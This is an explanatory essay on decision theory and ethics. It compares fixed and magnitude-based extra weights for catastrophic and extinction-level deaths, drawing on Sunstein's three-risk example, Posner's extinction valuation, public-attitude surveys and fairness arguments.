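# Extra weight for catastrophic and extinction-level harms: fixed weights and weights that grow with the size of the harm

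## Expected harm and two ways of adding weight to it

Analysts usually compare risks by their expected harm. They list the possible outcomes of a decision, multiply the size of the harm in each by its probability, and add up the results. Some philosophers, economists and lawyers think this undercounts catastrophes, and that a disaster that kills millions should count for more in a decision than its probability multiplied by its death toll. Any such increase is an extra weight. It can be fixed, so that every death in a catastrophe counts ten times, say, or it can grow with the number of people who die. The two kinds of weight lead to similar conclusions for many risks, but differ for the very largest harms, including human extinction.

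### Expected harm

In *Catastrophic Risk*, the philosopher Stefánsson uses "risk" to mean an outcome worse than the present state of things, paired with a probability above zero that it happens. A probability is a number between 0 (impossible) and 1 (certain). Russian roulette with one loaded chamber out of six carries a 1/6 probability of death. Some probabilities come from physical calculation, like the chance that an asteroid hits the Earth, and others only express how confident somebody is, but the arithmetic is the same for both.

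The legal scholar Cass Sunstein set out an example in 2007 that will be useful throughout, and which Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, take up. Sunstein imagined a government facing three environmental problems. One brings a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people will die, and otherwise nobody does. Another brings a 50% chance that 400 people will die. The last will kill 200 people for certain. The expected harm of each, in deaths, is:

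- the one-in-a-million risk: 0.000001 × 200,000,000 = 200
- the coin-flip risk: 0.5 × 400 = 200
- the certain loss: 1 × 200 = 200

"Expected" here means the average over a great many repetitions of the same gamble. The one-in-a-million risk has 200 expected deaths, but it will almost surely kill no one and cannot kill exactly 200.

Standard cost-benefit analysis adds no extra weight to the expected deaths and converts them into money by multiplying them by the value of a statistical life. This value is the sum a society will pay for many small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. Rheinberger and Treich give the US Environmental Protection Agency's figure at the time as about $8 million. At that price, removing any one of Sunstein's three problems is worth $1.6 billion, so the government has no reason to start with one rather than another.

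Sunstein disagreed and would have put the one-in-a-million risk first. In his view, losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population, would do society far more than a million times the harm of losing 200 people, so the larger loss should get extra weight.

### Expected utility

Most decisions involve more than deaths, and a decision-maker may not think each further death exactly as bad as the one before. Expected utility theory handles both complications by replacing the number of deaths with a utility, a number for how good or how preferable an outcome is, and then taking the same probability-weighted average. According to the theory, a decision-maker should choose the act with the highest average.

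The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Suppose carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains, getting wet 0, and staying dry without the umbrella 10. Leaving the umbrella then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the walker ranks the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4.

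The spacing of the numbers changed the advice, and extra weight for catastrophes also works through spacing. If 200 deaths have a utility of −200 and 200 million deaths have a utility of −200 million, expected utility is expected harm with a minus sign. If 200 million deaths instead have a utility of −2 billion, the calculation is still an ordinary expected utility calculation, but a one-in-a-million risk of 200 million deaths becomes ten times as bad as the certain loss of 200 lives.

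However, as Stefánsson points out, once the utilities are settled, an expected utility maximiser gives no extra weight to an outcome because it falls below some threshold for "catastrophe". Someone who has already put the full badness of mass death into the utilities, and then multiplies it by ten because the outcome is catastrophic, is no longer following expected utility theory. So it matters a good deal whether an extra weight applies to a count of deaths or to a measure that already includes everything bad about the outcome. The formulas below apply the weight to deaths.

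### The two formulas

Write N for the number of deaths in an outcome. With no extra weight, the outcome counts as N.

A fixed weight needs two more numbers, a harm threshold T above which outcomes are catastrophic and a multiplier k. An outcome then counts as

- N, if N is below T
- k × N, if N is T or more

A magnitude-based weight needs only an exponent α (alpha) greater than 1. An outcome counts as

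- N^α, which is the same as N × N^(α − 1)

The second way of writing it shows the weight on each death, N^(α − 1), which rises as N rises. If α is 1, each death has a weight of 1, so there is no extra weight. With either formula, the decision-maker then multiplies each outcome's score by its probability and adds up the results, as before.

With k = 10 and T = one million, Sunstein's one-in-a-million risk is above the threshold and scores 0.000001 × 10 × 200,000,000 = 2,000. The coin-flip risk and the certain loss are far below the threshold, so both stay at 200. With α = 1.2 instead, the one-in-a-million risk scores about 9,146, which is a millionth of 200 million to the power 1.2 (about 9.146 billion). The coin-flip risk scores about 663, which is half of 400 to the power 1.2 (about 1,326). The certain loss scores 200 to the power 1.2, or about 577.

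| Sunstein's risks | Expected harm | Fixed weight (k = 10, T = one million) | Magnitude-based weight (α = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths | 200 | 2,000 | 9,146 |
| 50% chance of 400 deaths | 200 | 200 | 663 |
| 200 certain deaths | 200 | 200 | 577 |

The unit in every column is one death in a separate accident. A score of 577 for the certain loss means that 200 people dying together count for nearly three times as much as 200 people dying separately. A magnitude-based weight has no threshold, so it already applies to disasters the size of a plane crash.

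The values 10 and 1.2 are only illustrations, so the table doesn't show that growing weights are generally heavier than fixed ones. With k = 100, the fixed weight would have given the one-in-a-million risk a score of 20,000. The two forms differ in what happens as the harm gets bigger, and the weight on each death shows this better than the totals do.

| Deaths in the outcome | Fixed weight per death | Magnitude-based weight per death |
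|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 1 | 2.9 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 million | 10 | 15.8 |
| 200 million | 10 | 45.7 |
| 8 billion | 10 | 95.6 |

Between 200 million deaths and 8 billion, which is roughly everyone alive, the fixed weight per death stays at 10, while the magnitude-based weight roughly doubles, from 45.7 to 95.6. Supporters of either weight think a death in a catastrophe deserves extra weight, but only supporters of the magnitude-based weight think it deserves more in a larger catastrophe.

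No extra weight is needed to hold that 8 billion deaths are worse than 200 million. Plain expected harm already counts the larger toll 40 times as heavily, because it is 40 times as large. The fixed weight keeps that ratio, scoring the two outcomes at 80 billion and 2 billion. Under the magnitude-based weight, the larger toll counts about 84 times as heavily, and only the excess over 40 is extra weight on the larger toll relative to the smaller. Expected harm already includes the number killed, which people sometimes overlook when they argue for a special rule for extinction on the ground that it would kill so many. A one-in-a-million chance of 8 billion deaths comes to 8,000 expected deaths without any special rule.

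Expected harm can be enough to condemn a project even without extra weight. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* considers an experiment for which other researchers had put an upper bound on the probability of global catastrophe that was low enough to neglect in most settings. The paper converts this bound into an expected number of deaths and argues that if nobody would allow the experiment if it were certain to kill that many people, nobody should allow it at that level of risk. The argument assumes that N deaths are at least N times as bad for society as one death. This allows for an exponent above 1 on the number of deaths, but the conclusion doesn't require one.

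### What the literatures call them

"Fixed" and "magnitude-based" are descriptive labels. Searching for them will turn up little, because work on extra weight is spread across several fields, each with its own terms.

Economists mostly use the term "catastrophe aversion." Rheinberger and Treich call a person catastrophe-averse if, at equal expected deaths, they prefer the risk whose deaths are less bunched together. A catastrophe-neutral person is indifferent, as in standard cost-benefit analysis, and a catastrophe-accepting person has the opposite preference. Rheinberger and Treich write the badness of d deaths as d raised to a power, and borrow the name "constant relative risk aversion" for this from the economics of money. A power above 1 represents aversion, and a power below 1 represents acceptance. Writers on accident risk call the same curve a disutility or social cost function. *Modeling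 the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* reports a common view in that field that the power should be above 1, but rejects every formula that depends only on the number of deaths. Some European safety regulators have built a similar exponent into their limits on accidents.

There are fewer terms for fixed weights. They are called a premium or a multiplier for catastrophic losses or, in the limiting case, absolute priority (philosophers also say lexical priority), where no ordinary benefit can outweigh any increase in the chance of catastrophe. A fixed weight is only partly a form of catastrophe aversion. With k = 10 and T = one million, the coin-flip risk and the certain loss tie at 200, although the deaths are more bunched in the coin-flip risk. Ties also occur above the threshold, where one million certain deaths score the same as a 0.5% chance of 200 million.

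Another kind of weight, based on rank, depends on where an outcome falls among the possible outcomes from worst to best, whatever its type or size. It comes from the debate over whether expected utility is the right theory of rational choice. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, lists risk aversion as one of four major challenges to the theory.

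### What counts as a catastrophe

A fixed weight is only as clear as the line it starts from, and writers on catastrophe draw that line in quite different places.

One approach is to define a catastrophe by how bad the outcome is. In the simplest version, which Stefánsson credits to the philosopher Martin Peterson, outcomes are ranked by utility and everything at or below a chosen value counts as a catastrophe. Governments do something similar but less formal. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) uses "catastrophic" for the top step of a five-step impact scale covering human welfare, essential services, the economy and four other dimensions. A failure of the drinking water supply moved up to that step in 2026 because further analysis showed much greater effects on essential services. A catastrophe in this sense can involve far fewer than millions of deaths.

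Other definitions of catastrophe are based on the number of people killed or affected. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths as an example of catastrophic harm, alongside severe disruption of the global order. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls a risk catastrophic if it affects about 10% of the world's population. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) reserve "global catastrophic risk" for the loss of 25% of humanity together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, and use "decimation risk" for a loss of 10%. They admit that the percentages are partly arbitrary, though 10% marks a loss with historical precedent and 25% marks one without.

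The choice between these thresholds changes the result in Sunstein's example. The example's 200 million deaths are 2.5% of a population of 8 billion. If T is a few million deaths, a fixed weight of 10 raises the score of the one-in-a-million risk to 2,000. If T is 25% of humanity, or 2 billion deaths, the same risk gets no extra weight and its score stays at 200, equal to the other two. The magnitude-based score of 9,146 does not depend on T.

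Many economists distinguish catastrophes from other harms by whether the deaths occur together. In 2000, a train accident at Kaprun killed 155 people, and Austria held two days of national mourning. Road accidents killed 552 people in the country in 2010, but few would call that a catastrophe. In 1980, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney defined the more catastrophic of two risks with the same expected deaths as the one with the larger possible death toll. By this definition, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is more catastrophic than one certain death. The definition ranks risks but doesn't classify outcomes, so it sets no threshold for what counts as a catastrophe. Rheinberger and Treich, who extend it to risks with many possible death tolls, mention that the US President and Vice President do not fly together. Flying separately doesn't change the expected number of deaths, but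 it makes it much less likely that both die.

The weight given to bunched deaths depends on which deaths count as one outcome. With α = 1.2, the Kaprun deaths count as about 425. Austria's road deaths of 2010 count as 552 if each happened in a separate accident, and as about 1,951 if the whole year's toll is a single outcome. Stefánsson suggests that it might be natural to treat deaths as a single outcome when one decision, such as a higher speed limit, caused them. A fixed weight has the same problem, because a long series of small accidents may reach T only if they are counted together. The judge Richard Posner defines a catastrophe as a harm so large and abrupt that it looks like a break with what came before, which avoids having to add up separate accidents. Arguably, Kaprun fits this definition and the road deaths do not, however many there are.

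Definitions often put extinction in its own category. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, and global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back civilisation at the global scale. Neither definition specifies a number of deaths. *The AI Risk Spectrum* bases the distinction on whether recovery is possible, as it is after a catastrophe but not after an existential one. On that view, extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) also includes irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent human disempowerment, and concludes that mortality alone cannot measure how severe existential catastrophes are.

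Both formulas are limited because they measure harm only by deaths. Under either one, a disaster that spared 10,000 people out of 8 billion would score within about two parts in a million of one that spared nobody. A decision-maker who thinks the survival of those 10,000 matters enormously has to treat extinction as a separate type of harm with its own multiplier, or measure harm by something other than deaths. If humanity permanently lost control of its future without any deaths, N and both scores would be zero.

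## Whether any extra weight is justified: uncounted losses, public attitudes and fairness

Sunstein may well be right that losing two-thirds of a country's people would do it disproportionate harm, but that harm comes from the consequences of the deaths. Survivors might have no working hospitals, courts or food supply, and many of them would die later. The death toll omits these harms, so it is a poor measure of the disaster. A multiplier is one way to account for them, but an analyst could in principle list and measure them instead. So before adding extra weight, a decision-maker should check whether it stands for losses that belong in the count.

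### Losses outside the death toll

Of the uncounted losses, social breakdown best supports Sunstein. A country can replace one nurse in a thousand, but if it loses two-thirds of its nurses in a month, along with two-thirds of the people who train them, patients who would otherwise have lived will die. The harm per death then rises with the number of deaths, as it does under a magnitude-based weight. How steeply it rises is an empirical question that depends on who dies and where. If 200 million deaths were spread evenly across the world, one person in forty would die, and every government might survive.

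Counting bereavement can be a reason to give deaths less weight when they happen together. In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling, whom Rheinberger and Treich quote, imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective, though nobody knows which. If each takes a different plane, one of them is sure to die and the other three are sure to mourn. If all four fly together, there is a 3/4 chance that nobody dies and a 1/4 chance that everybody does. Either way, each person's risk is 1/4 and the expected number of deaths is one. Schelling thought society should encourage them to fly together, because this nearly eliminates the prospect of bereavement. Grief is probably greatest after a disaster that kills many people and leaves many others to mourn them, whereas extinction would leave nobody to grieve.

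Some harms also seem worse because nobody can undo them. Sunstein has argued that society should pay extra to avoid irreversible harm, as an investor pays for an option, because this keeps choices open while people learn more. The idea goes back to a 1974 paper by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. An invented example shows that the argument works without giving irreversible harms extra weight.

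Suppose a regulator can approve a pesticide now or test it for a year first. There is a 90% chance that the pesticide is safe and would bring $100 million in benefits, and a 10% chance that it is harmful and would cause an irreversible net loss of $600 million. Approving it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600, or $30 million. Testing would show for certain whether the pesticide is harmful, but the delay would cost $15 million in lost benefits if it is safe. Testing first therefore has an expected value of 0.9 × 85, or $76.5 million, so the regulator should wait. If the regulator could instead withdraw a harmful pesticide after a net loss of only $50 million, immediate approval would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50, or $85 million, and would be better than waiting.

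The regulator in this example only compares expected values, and that comparison already shows that waiting is worth more when the harm is irreversible. Extinction is completely irreversible, so keeping options open is highly valuable wherever people would learn something useful from the delay. But delay can also do irreversible harm, since patients can die waiting for a drug and money spent on precautions often can't be recovered.

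### Counting the same loss twice

Suppose that, for every person killed directly in Sunstein's one-in-a-million disaster, social breakdown would do further harm as bad as nine more deaths. The disaster would then count as 2 billion deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance of it would score 2,000, the same as a fixed weight of 10 gave on the original toll. Including the breakdown and also applying the weight would raise the score to 20,000 and count the breakdown twice.

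One way to tell whether a weight stands in for uncounted losses is to ask its supporters whether they would keep it if the count already included every consequence. Those who would drop it are using k or α as a rough estimate of unmeasured losses. This is reasonable when the losses are real and hard to value, but the weight should then shrink as measurements improve, and its size should be based on evidence about how societies recover from disasters. Those who would keep it believe that a catastrophe is worse than the sum of its harms. They need a different argument, and they usually appeal to public attitudes or fairness.

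The double count is easy to miss when the multiplier is inside a price. In a 2004 book, Posner estimated the benefit of preventing human extinction in the year 2100, assuming a population of 12 billion and a value of a statistical life of $28 million:

12,000,000,000 × $28,000,000 = $336,000,000,000,000,000

Posner's price for human extinction comes to $336 quadrillion. According to Rheinberger and Treich, he deliberately kept the value per life high to reflect the horror of extinction. At the $8 million per life that the Environmental Protection Agency used, the same population comes to $96 quadrillion, so Posner's price already includes a fixed weight of 3.5. Multiplying the $336 quadrillion again because extinction is uniquely horrible would count the horror twice.

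Posner's total of $336 quadrillion is about 3,000 years of the world's present output, so nobody could pay it. The value of a statistical life applies to small reductions in risk, so his total is useful only for pricing small cuts in the chance of extinction. Lowering that chance by one in a million would be worth $336 billion at Posner's price and $96 billion at the agency's. Critics such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom think even Posner's total is far too small, because it covers only the people alive in 2100 and not those who might have lived later.

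### How far ordinary cost-benefit analysis goes

Even without Posner's premium, a government can justify a great deal of prevention. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make the case for the United States, counting only American lives. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and their calculation runs as follows:

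- With a world population below 9 billion, each American has at least a 5/9 chance of dying in a global catastrophe, if one happens.
- A ten-year programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion. They judge that it would cut the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
- Each American's risk of death then falls by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 lives in expectation among 330 million people.
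- At $7 million per life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit arrives only at the end of the decade, and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The programme's benefits far exceed its cost. About 80% of the years of life it would save belong to Americans already alive, so the benefit is still about $517 billion if later generations are given no weight. Shulman and Thornley consider their inputs cautious. The benefits come to more than 20 times the cost with a reduction of 0.5 points, the Department's main value of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%.

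The weakest input is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which no data directly support. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds like this one and judge whether the programme would prevent a global catastrophe in one of every thousand. The estimate could fall by more than a third, to about 0.062 points, before the programme's costs exceeded its benefits. The pandemic measures have firmer support. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost.

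The US government would spend far more on preventing catastrophes if it applied its usual method, so governments' neglect of them is not evidence that expected harm undervalues them. A fixed weight of 10 would raise the most the US government should pay for the same 0.1-point reduction from $646 billion to about $6.5 trillion, roughly a fifth of the country's yearly output. Supporters of the weight have to justify that increase.

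Shulman and Thornley do suggest one modest premium, for deaths from nuclear winter and engineered pandemics. The Environmental Protection Agency and the UK Treasury have both recommended a higher value of a statistical life for cancer than for accidents, because cancer is usually a more unpleasant way to die, and Shulman and Thornley think the same reasoning covers these deaths. This works like a fixed weight on a type of harm, but the reason for it is each victim's suffering, so it would apply equally to one person who starved alone.

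### Whether extinction is bad beyond the deaths

The people who would never be born may be the largest uncounted loss, and philosophers disagree about whether to count them. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, classifies the positions by separating the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Almost everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it involved suffering or early death, but philosophers disagree about whether the state would be bad.

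What Torres calls equivalence views hold that extinction is bad only to the extent that the process of going extinct is bad. If a virus killed everyone, it would be the worst possible disaster because it would have the highest possible death toll. If everyone freely decided not to have children, humanity would also disappear, but nothing bad need have happened. The philosopher Jan Narveson concluded from a view of this kind that people have no duty to keep humanity going. Torres also holds an equivalence view, on which extinction differs from other disasters only in degree.

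On further-loss views, humanity's absence is a loss in addition to any deaths that cause it. The best-known argument is Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills 100%. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because killing the last 1% would also prevent everything humanity might have gone on to do. Further-loss theorists disagree about what would be lost. Some count future happy lives, which a few writers estimate at 10^58 or more if digital people fill the universe. Others point to unfinished projects, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe, or to the disappearance of what may be the only beings able to act on moral reasons. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable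 crimes", even though nobody would die early as a result.

The main question is whether an outcome can be bad if it is bad for nobody. An equivalence theorist can say that once humanity has gone, nobody is left to suffer from its absence. A total utilitarian replies that a universe with more happy lives is better, whether or not anyone would have missed them. Torres also describes pro-extinctionists, who think that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Most of them still condemn any way of bringing about extinction that involves killing or suffering.

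None of these views fits a weight on deaths very well. An equivalence theorist has no reason to treat extinction differently from any other disaster with nearly the same toll and the same suffering. A further-loss theorist needs the badness to jump when the last people die, and a magnitude-based weight barely produces a jump. With α = 1.2 and 8 billion people, the last 1% of deaths contributes about 1.2% of the total score. To make those last 80 million deaths count for more than the 7.92 billion before them, as Parfit's comparison requires, α would have to be about 69. A fixed weight with T set at the whole population produces a jump, but its size depends on how many people are alive at the time rather than on how many would have lived afterwards, which determines the loss Parfit had in mind.

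A further-loss theorist can avoid both problems, without a multiplier, by adding the lost future to the harm of extinction as a separate item. But if that item is as large as 10^58 lives, it is hard to stop it from outweighing everything else, and Shulman and Thornley object to it for this reason. A government that counted such a loss in full would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not keep it in office. This objection concerns what democracies can adopt and leaves open whether the further-loss view is true.

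### What people prefer when asked

If the public minds large accidents more than small ones that do the same total harm, a government might owe catastrophes extra weight simply because its citizens want it. However, Rheinberger and Treich reviewed the surveys that asked about this directly and found that most respondents tended to mind the small accidents more. Officials have long believed the opposite. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, wrote in 1975 that people appear to accept a much greater toll from many small accidents than from rare severe ones.

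In 1984 Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, although reducing the large accidents would have lowered expected deaths by 10%. Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes (1995) asked 222 people about the London Underground. Only 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. When asked how to allocate a safety budget, 23% preferred to spend it on preventing large accidents.

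Answers like these show which way people lean but not how strongly. Marcus Abrahamsson and Henrik Johansson (2006) and Christoph Rheinberger (2010) estimated the exponent on deaths with a chain of gambles. Each respondent states the death toll that would make two gambles equally bad, and the researcher uses that number in the next pair. Repeating this gives a series of tolls, each worse than the last by the same amount. If the gaps between tolls widen as the tolls rise, each further death counts for less. Abrahamsson and Johansson used tolls of up to 1,000 and Rheinberger tolls of up to 100, and in both studies most people's exponents were below 1. Rheinberger also had people choose between road-safety policies that varied the frequency of accidents and the number killed, from one to six deaths a year, and estimated an exponent of 0.84. At that value, six deaths together count as about 4.5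 separate ones.

Some studies, however, did find catastrophe aversion. Hubert and colleagues (1991) asked 22 senior French administrators what chance of a 100-death accident, or of a 1,000-death accident, would be as bad as a one-in-ten chance of ten deaths. Somebody who cared only about expected deaths would answer one in a hundred and one in a thousand. The administrators' answers showed strong catastrophe aversion. But the sample was tiny, and because the administrators were responsible for local safety, they may have been thinking of their own position as well as the victims.

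Itaoka and colleagues (2006) also found aversion, in a larger range of 4,000 to 20,000 deaths. They asked people what they would pay to reduce risks from fossil fuels and nuclear power. Respondents considered how many people a nuclear accident would kill but not how likely it was. This might reflect a view about large numbers of deaths or a dread of radiation. Rheinberger and Treich favour dread as the explanation for the contrast with road accidents, which are familiar and which drivers feel able to control. If they are right, the study supports extra weight for nuclear accidents more than for large accidents.

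An earlier result that supported aversion failed to replicate. Hammerton and colleagues (1982) asked whether society should sacrifice one anonymous person to save 99 others, or let each of the 100 run an independent 1/100 risk of death. Of 118 people, 100 approved of the sacrifice, which rules out several deaths at once. When Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred to let all 100 people run the risk.

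The wording of a question can also reverse people's answers. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), a disease threatens 600 people. One programme leaves exactly 400 dead, and the other carries a 2/3 chance that all 600 die and a 1/3 chance that nobody does. When the description mentioned only the lives saved, 72% chose the certain result, compared with 22% when it mentioned only deaths. When James Druckman (2001) gave both the deaths and the survivors for each programme, 43% chose the certain result. The same people's answers could therefore give an exponent above 1 with one wording and below 1 with the other.

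### Later studies, and how much the answers settle

Most of these researchers asked what people preferred. Yeo's *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences* argues that this is the wrong question for ethics, since people can prefer an act without thinking it right. Some of Yeo's respondents read about a ship's captain who finds 50 people on an island in a storm. The captain can save 45 for certain, or attempt a rescue with a 90% chance of saving all 50 and a 10% chance of saving nobody. Others read about a release of toxic gas with the same numbers. In further versions, the chance of saving everyone was 10%. Respondents said whether morality required the safe option, required the gamble or permitted either.

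Requiring the safe option was the least popular answer in both stories. This result is weak because only 201 of 400 recruits passed an attention check and gave usable answers, and the uneven split among the three answers could be due to chance. Changing the probability from 90% to 10% made no detectable difference. Yeo warns that judgments might differ for enormous harms with tiny probabilities, such as 0.001%.

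The experiments in *Eliciting Public Risk Preferences in Emergency Situations* raise a problem for the exponents below 1. Subjects chose between options for rescuing people from fires, air crashes and accidents at sea. They tended to take the risky option, which would normally suggest that they give each further death less weight. But they were about as willing to save one more life when many people were in danger as when few were. In further experiments, the researchers allowed for people treating probabilities as larger or smaller than stated, and most subjects then appeared to give each further death more weight. People can therefore prefer risky rescues and still give each further death more weight. Researchers who assume that survey subjects take probabilities at face value will confuse attitudes to risk with the weight people give to deaths.

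For extinction, the main limitation of the surveys is the range of death tolls they cover. Most of those in Rheinberger and Treich's review stop below 1,000 deaths, and only one, by Sunstein, goes up to 200 million. Extending a curve from the smaller numbers gives absurd results. With Rheinberger's exponent of 0.84, the deaths of all 8 billion people would count as about 208 million separate deaths, a conclusion that respondents in the road-safety experiment were never asked to accept. Respondents were also picturing accidents that society survives. The questions did not include social breakdown or the loss of future generations, the two strongest reasons for treating extinction differently.

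The choices were also hypothetical and had no consequences for respondents, who may have substituted their own probabilities for the stated ones. Manghi and Di Cagno cite research on the war in Ukraine in which some people dismissed the possibility of nuclear escalation while others were highly alarmed by it. Two respondents who differed this much about the risk could give opposite answers to the same question about it, even if they agreed about how bad the deaths would be.

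Even a perfect survey would not show which attitude is right. Slovic, whose 1984 survey found little concern for large accidents, does not treat that attitude as a guide to policy. In *Valuing life*, Slovic argues that the way people value lives is deeply incoherent, because they go to great lengths to protect a single life at risk but value the same life less when it is one of many in danger. If people are numb to large numbers, an exponent below 1 measures their numbness, and a regulator has no reason to copy it. Results that favour extra weight need the same scepticism, since dread of radiation is no better a guide to how bad 20,000 deaths are. Yeo cautions that rejecting a moral judgment takes independent evidence of a mistake, not merely a conflict with the theory under test. Numbing and the effects of wording are evidence of that kind, so the surveys are weak grounds for or against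 extra weight on the largest harms. They do show that officials should not assume the public supports it.

### Avoiding catastrophe and sharing risk fairly

Some answers that look like acceptance of catastrophe are really about fairness. Keller and Sarin described 100 islanders who are susceptible to a fatal disease and a doctor with too little serum. If everyone gets the same small dose, each islander has a 10% chance of dying. If the 50 northerners get all the serum, each northerner has a 5% chance of dying and each southerner a 15% chance. Ten people die on average under either plan, and 52 of 53 respondents chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich classify this choice as catastrophe-accepting because equal doses make the number of deaths more variable. But the standard deviation is 3.00 deaths with equal doses and 2.96 without, a difference that is unlikely to have driven the choice.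 When Keller and Sarin also asked which plan was fairer, the answers matched the preferences almost perfectly.

In 1980 Keeney proved that this conflict is general when people's risks are independent. Suppose one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe. Exactly one person dies, but the risk is as unequal as it can be. If each instead tosses a separate coin and dies on tails, the risk is equal, and so fairer, and the expected number of deaths is still one. But there is now a 1/4 chance that both die, which was impossible before.

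The conflict is not inevitable when risks are linked, as an example by the economist Peter Diamond shows. One coin toss now settles the fate of both people:

| Arrangement | Heads | Tails | Chance of dying, Ann | Chance of dying, Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common fate | both live | both die | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Coin picks the victim | Ben dies | Ann dies | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Ben is doomed | Ben dies | Ben dies | 0 | 1 |

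Every row has one expected death. Somebody who wants to avoid catastrophe will reject the common fate, since it is the only arrangement in which two people can die. Somebody who wants equal chances will reject the arrangement that dooms Ben. Letting the coin pick the victim satisfies both, but it always ends with one person alive and one dead, and somebody who dislikes that inequality will prefer the common fate. On this view of fairness, a disaster that kills everyone has something in its favour, because nobody does worse than anyone else.

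Economists make such attitudes precise with a social welfare function, a formula that turns everybody's well-being into one score for society. A utilitarian function adds up well-being. A prioritarian function gives more importance to the worse off, by applying a curve such as the square root before adding. It can do this before the event (ex ante), to each person's expected well-being, or after it (ex post), to the well-being each person ends up with. If being alive counts as 1 and being dead as 0, the scores are:

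| Social welfare function | Common fate | Coin picks the victim | Ben is doomed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ex ante prioritarian (square root) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Ex post prioritarian (square root) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Square root of society's average | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Square of society's average | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The top three functions are neutral between bunched and separate deaths, since they give the common fate the same score as choosing the victim by coin toss. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2012), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, prove that this holds in general for all three and for standard cost-benefit analysis, even when everyone is equally wealthy. Each method adds up a separate term for each person, so Ben's death does not change Ann's term. The leading economic models of climate change use a utilitarian function, so they are neutral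 too.

To prefer separate deaths, a planner has to work out how well society as a whole does in each outcome and apply the curve to that. Taking the square root of the average produces catastrophe aversion, while squaring it produces catastrophe acceptance. The economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed a function with a curve similar to the square out of concern for equality after the event. A planner who starts from fairness can therefore give deaths that occur together less weight than separate ones.

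One drawback of catastrophe aversion is that, under a magnitude-based weight, the importance of saving one person depends on how many others die in the same event. With α = 1.2, saving one more person from a disaster that will kill 200 others anyway lowers the score by about 3.5, while saving three people from three separate accidents lowers it by only 3. A rescue service that followed the formula and could not do both would save the one person and let the three die.

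Extra weight can also lead a planner to choose an arrangement that everyone concerned would reject. Suppose the common fate improves, so that Ann and Ben both live with probability 55% and both die with probability 45%. Each now has a better chance of living than the 50% they get when a coin picks one of them to die, and expected deaths fall from 1 to 0.9. But with α = 1.2, two deaths together count as 2.3, so the expected weighted harm is 1.03 under the common fate and 1 under the coin. The planner would choose the coin, although Ann and Ben would both vote against it and more people would die on average. Fleurbaey has defended overruling people in this way, arguing that a planner can know how an arrangement will turn out for the group as a whole, while each member knows only their own odds.

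## Fixed weights by type of harm: a multiplier or absolute priority

A decision-maker who still thinks catastrophes deserve extra weight has to decide how much. A finite multiplier gives a catastrophe more weight but still allows large enough ordinary benefits to outweigh it, while under absolute priority no amount of ordinary benefit can. Both need a threshold of harm above which the extra weight applies, and many of their problems come from that threshold.

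### One multiplier for every catastrophe

A finite multiplier gives every catastrophe the same weight k, so a planner comparing two catastrophes ranks them by expected deaths alone. A 1% chance of 2 million deaths means 20,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-100,000 chance of 8 billion deaths means 80,000. The extinction risk therefore counts as four times as bad whether k is 10 or 1,000. If someone adopts a fixed weight because extinction seems uniquely bad, the weight won't set extinction apart from other catastrophes unless they set the threshold T at the whole population.

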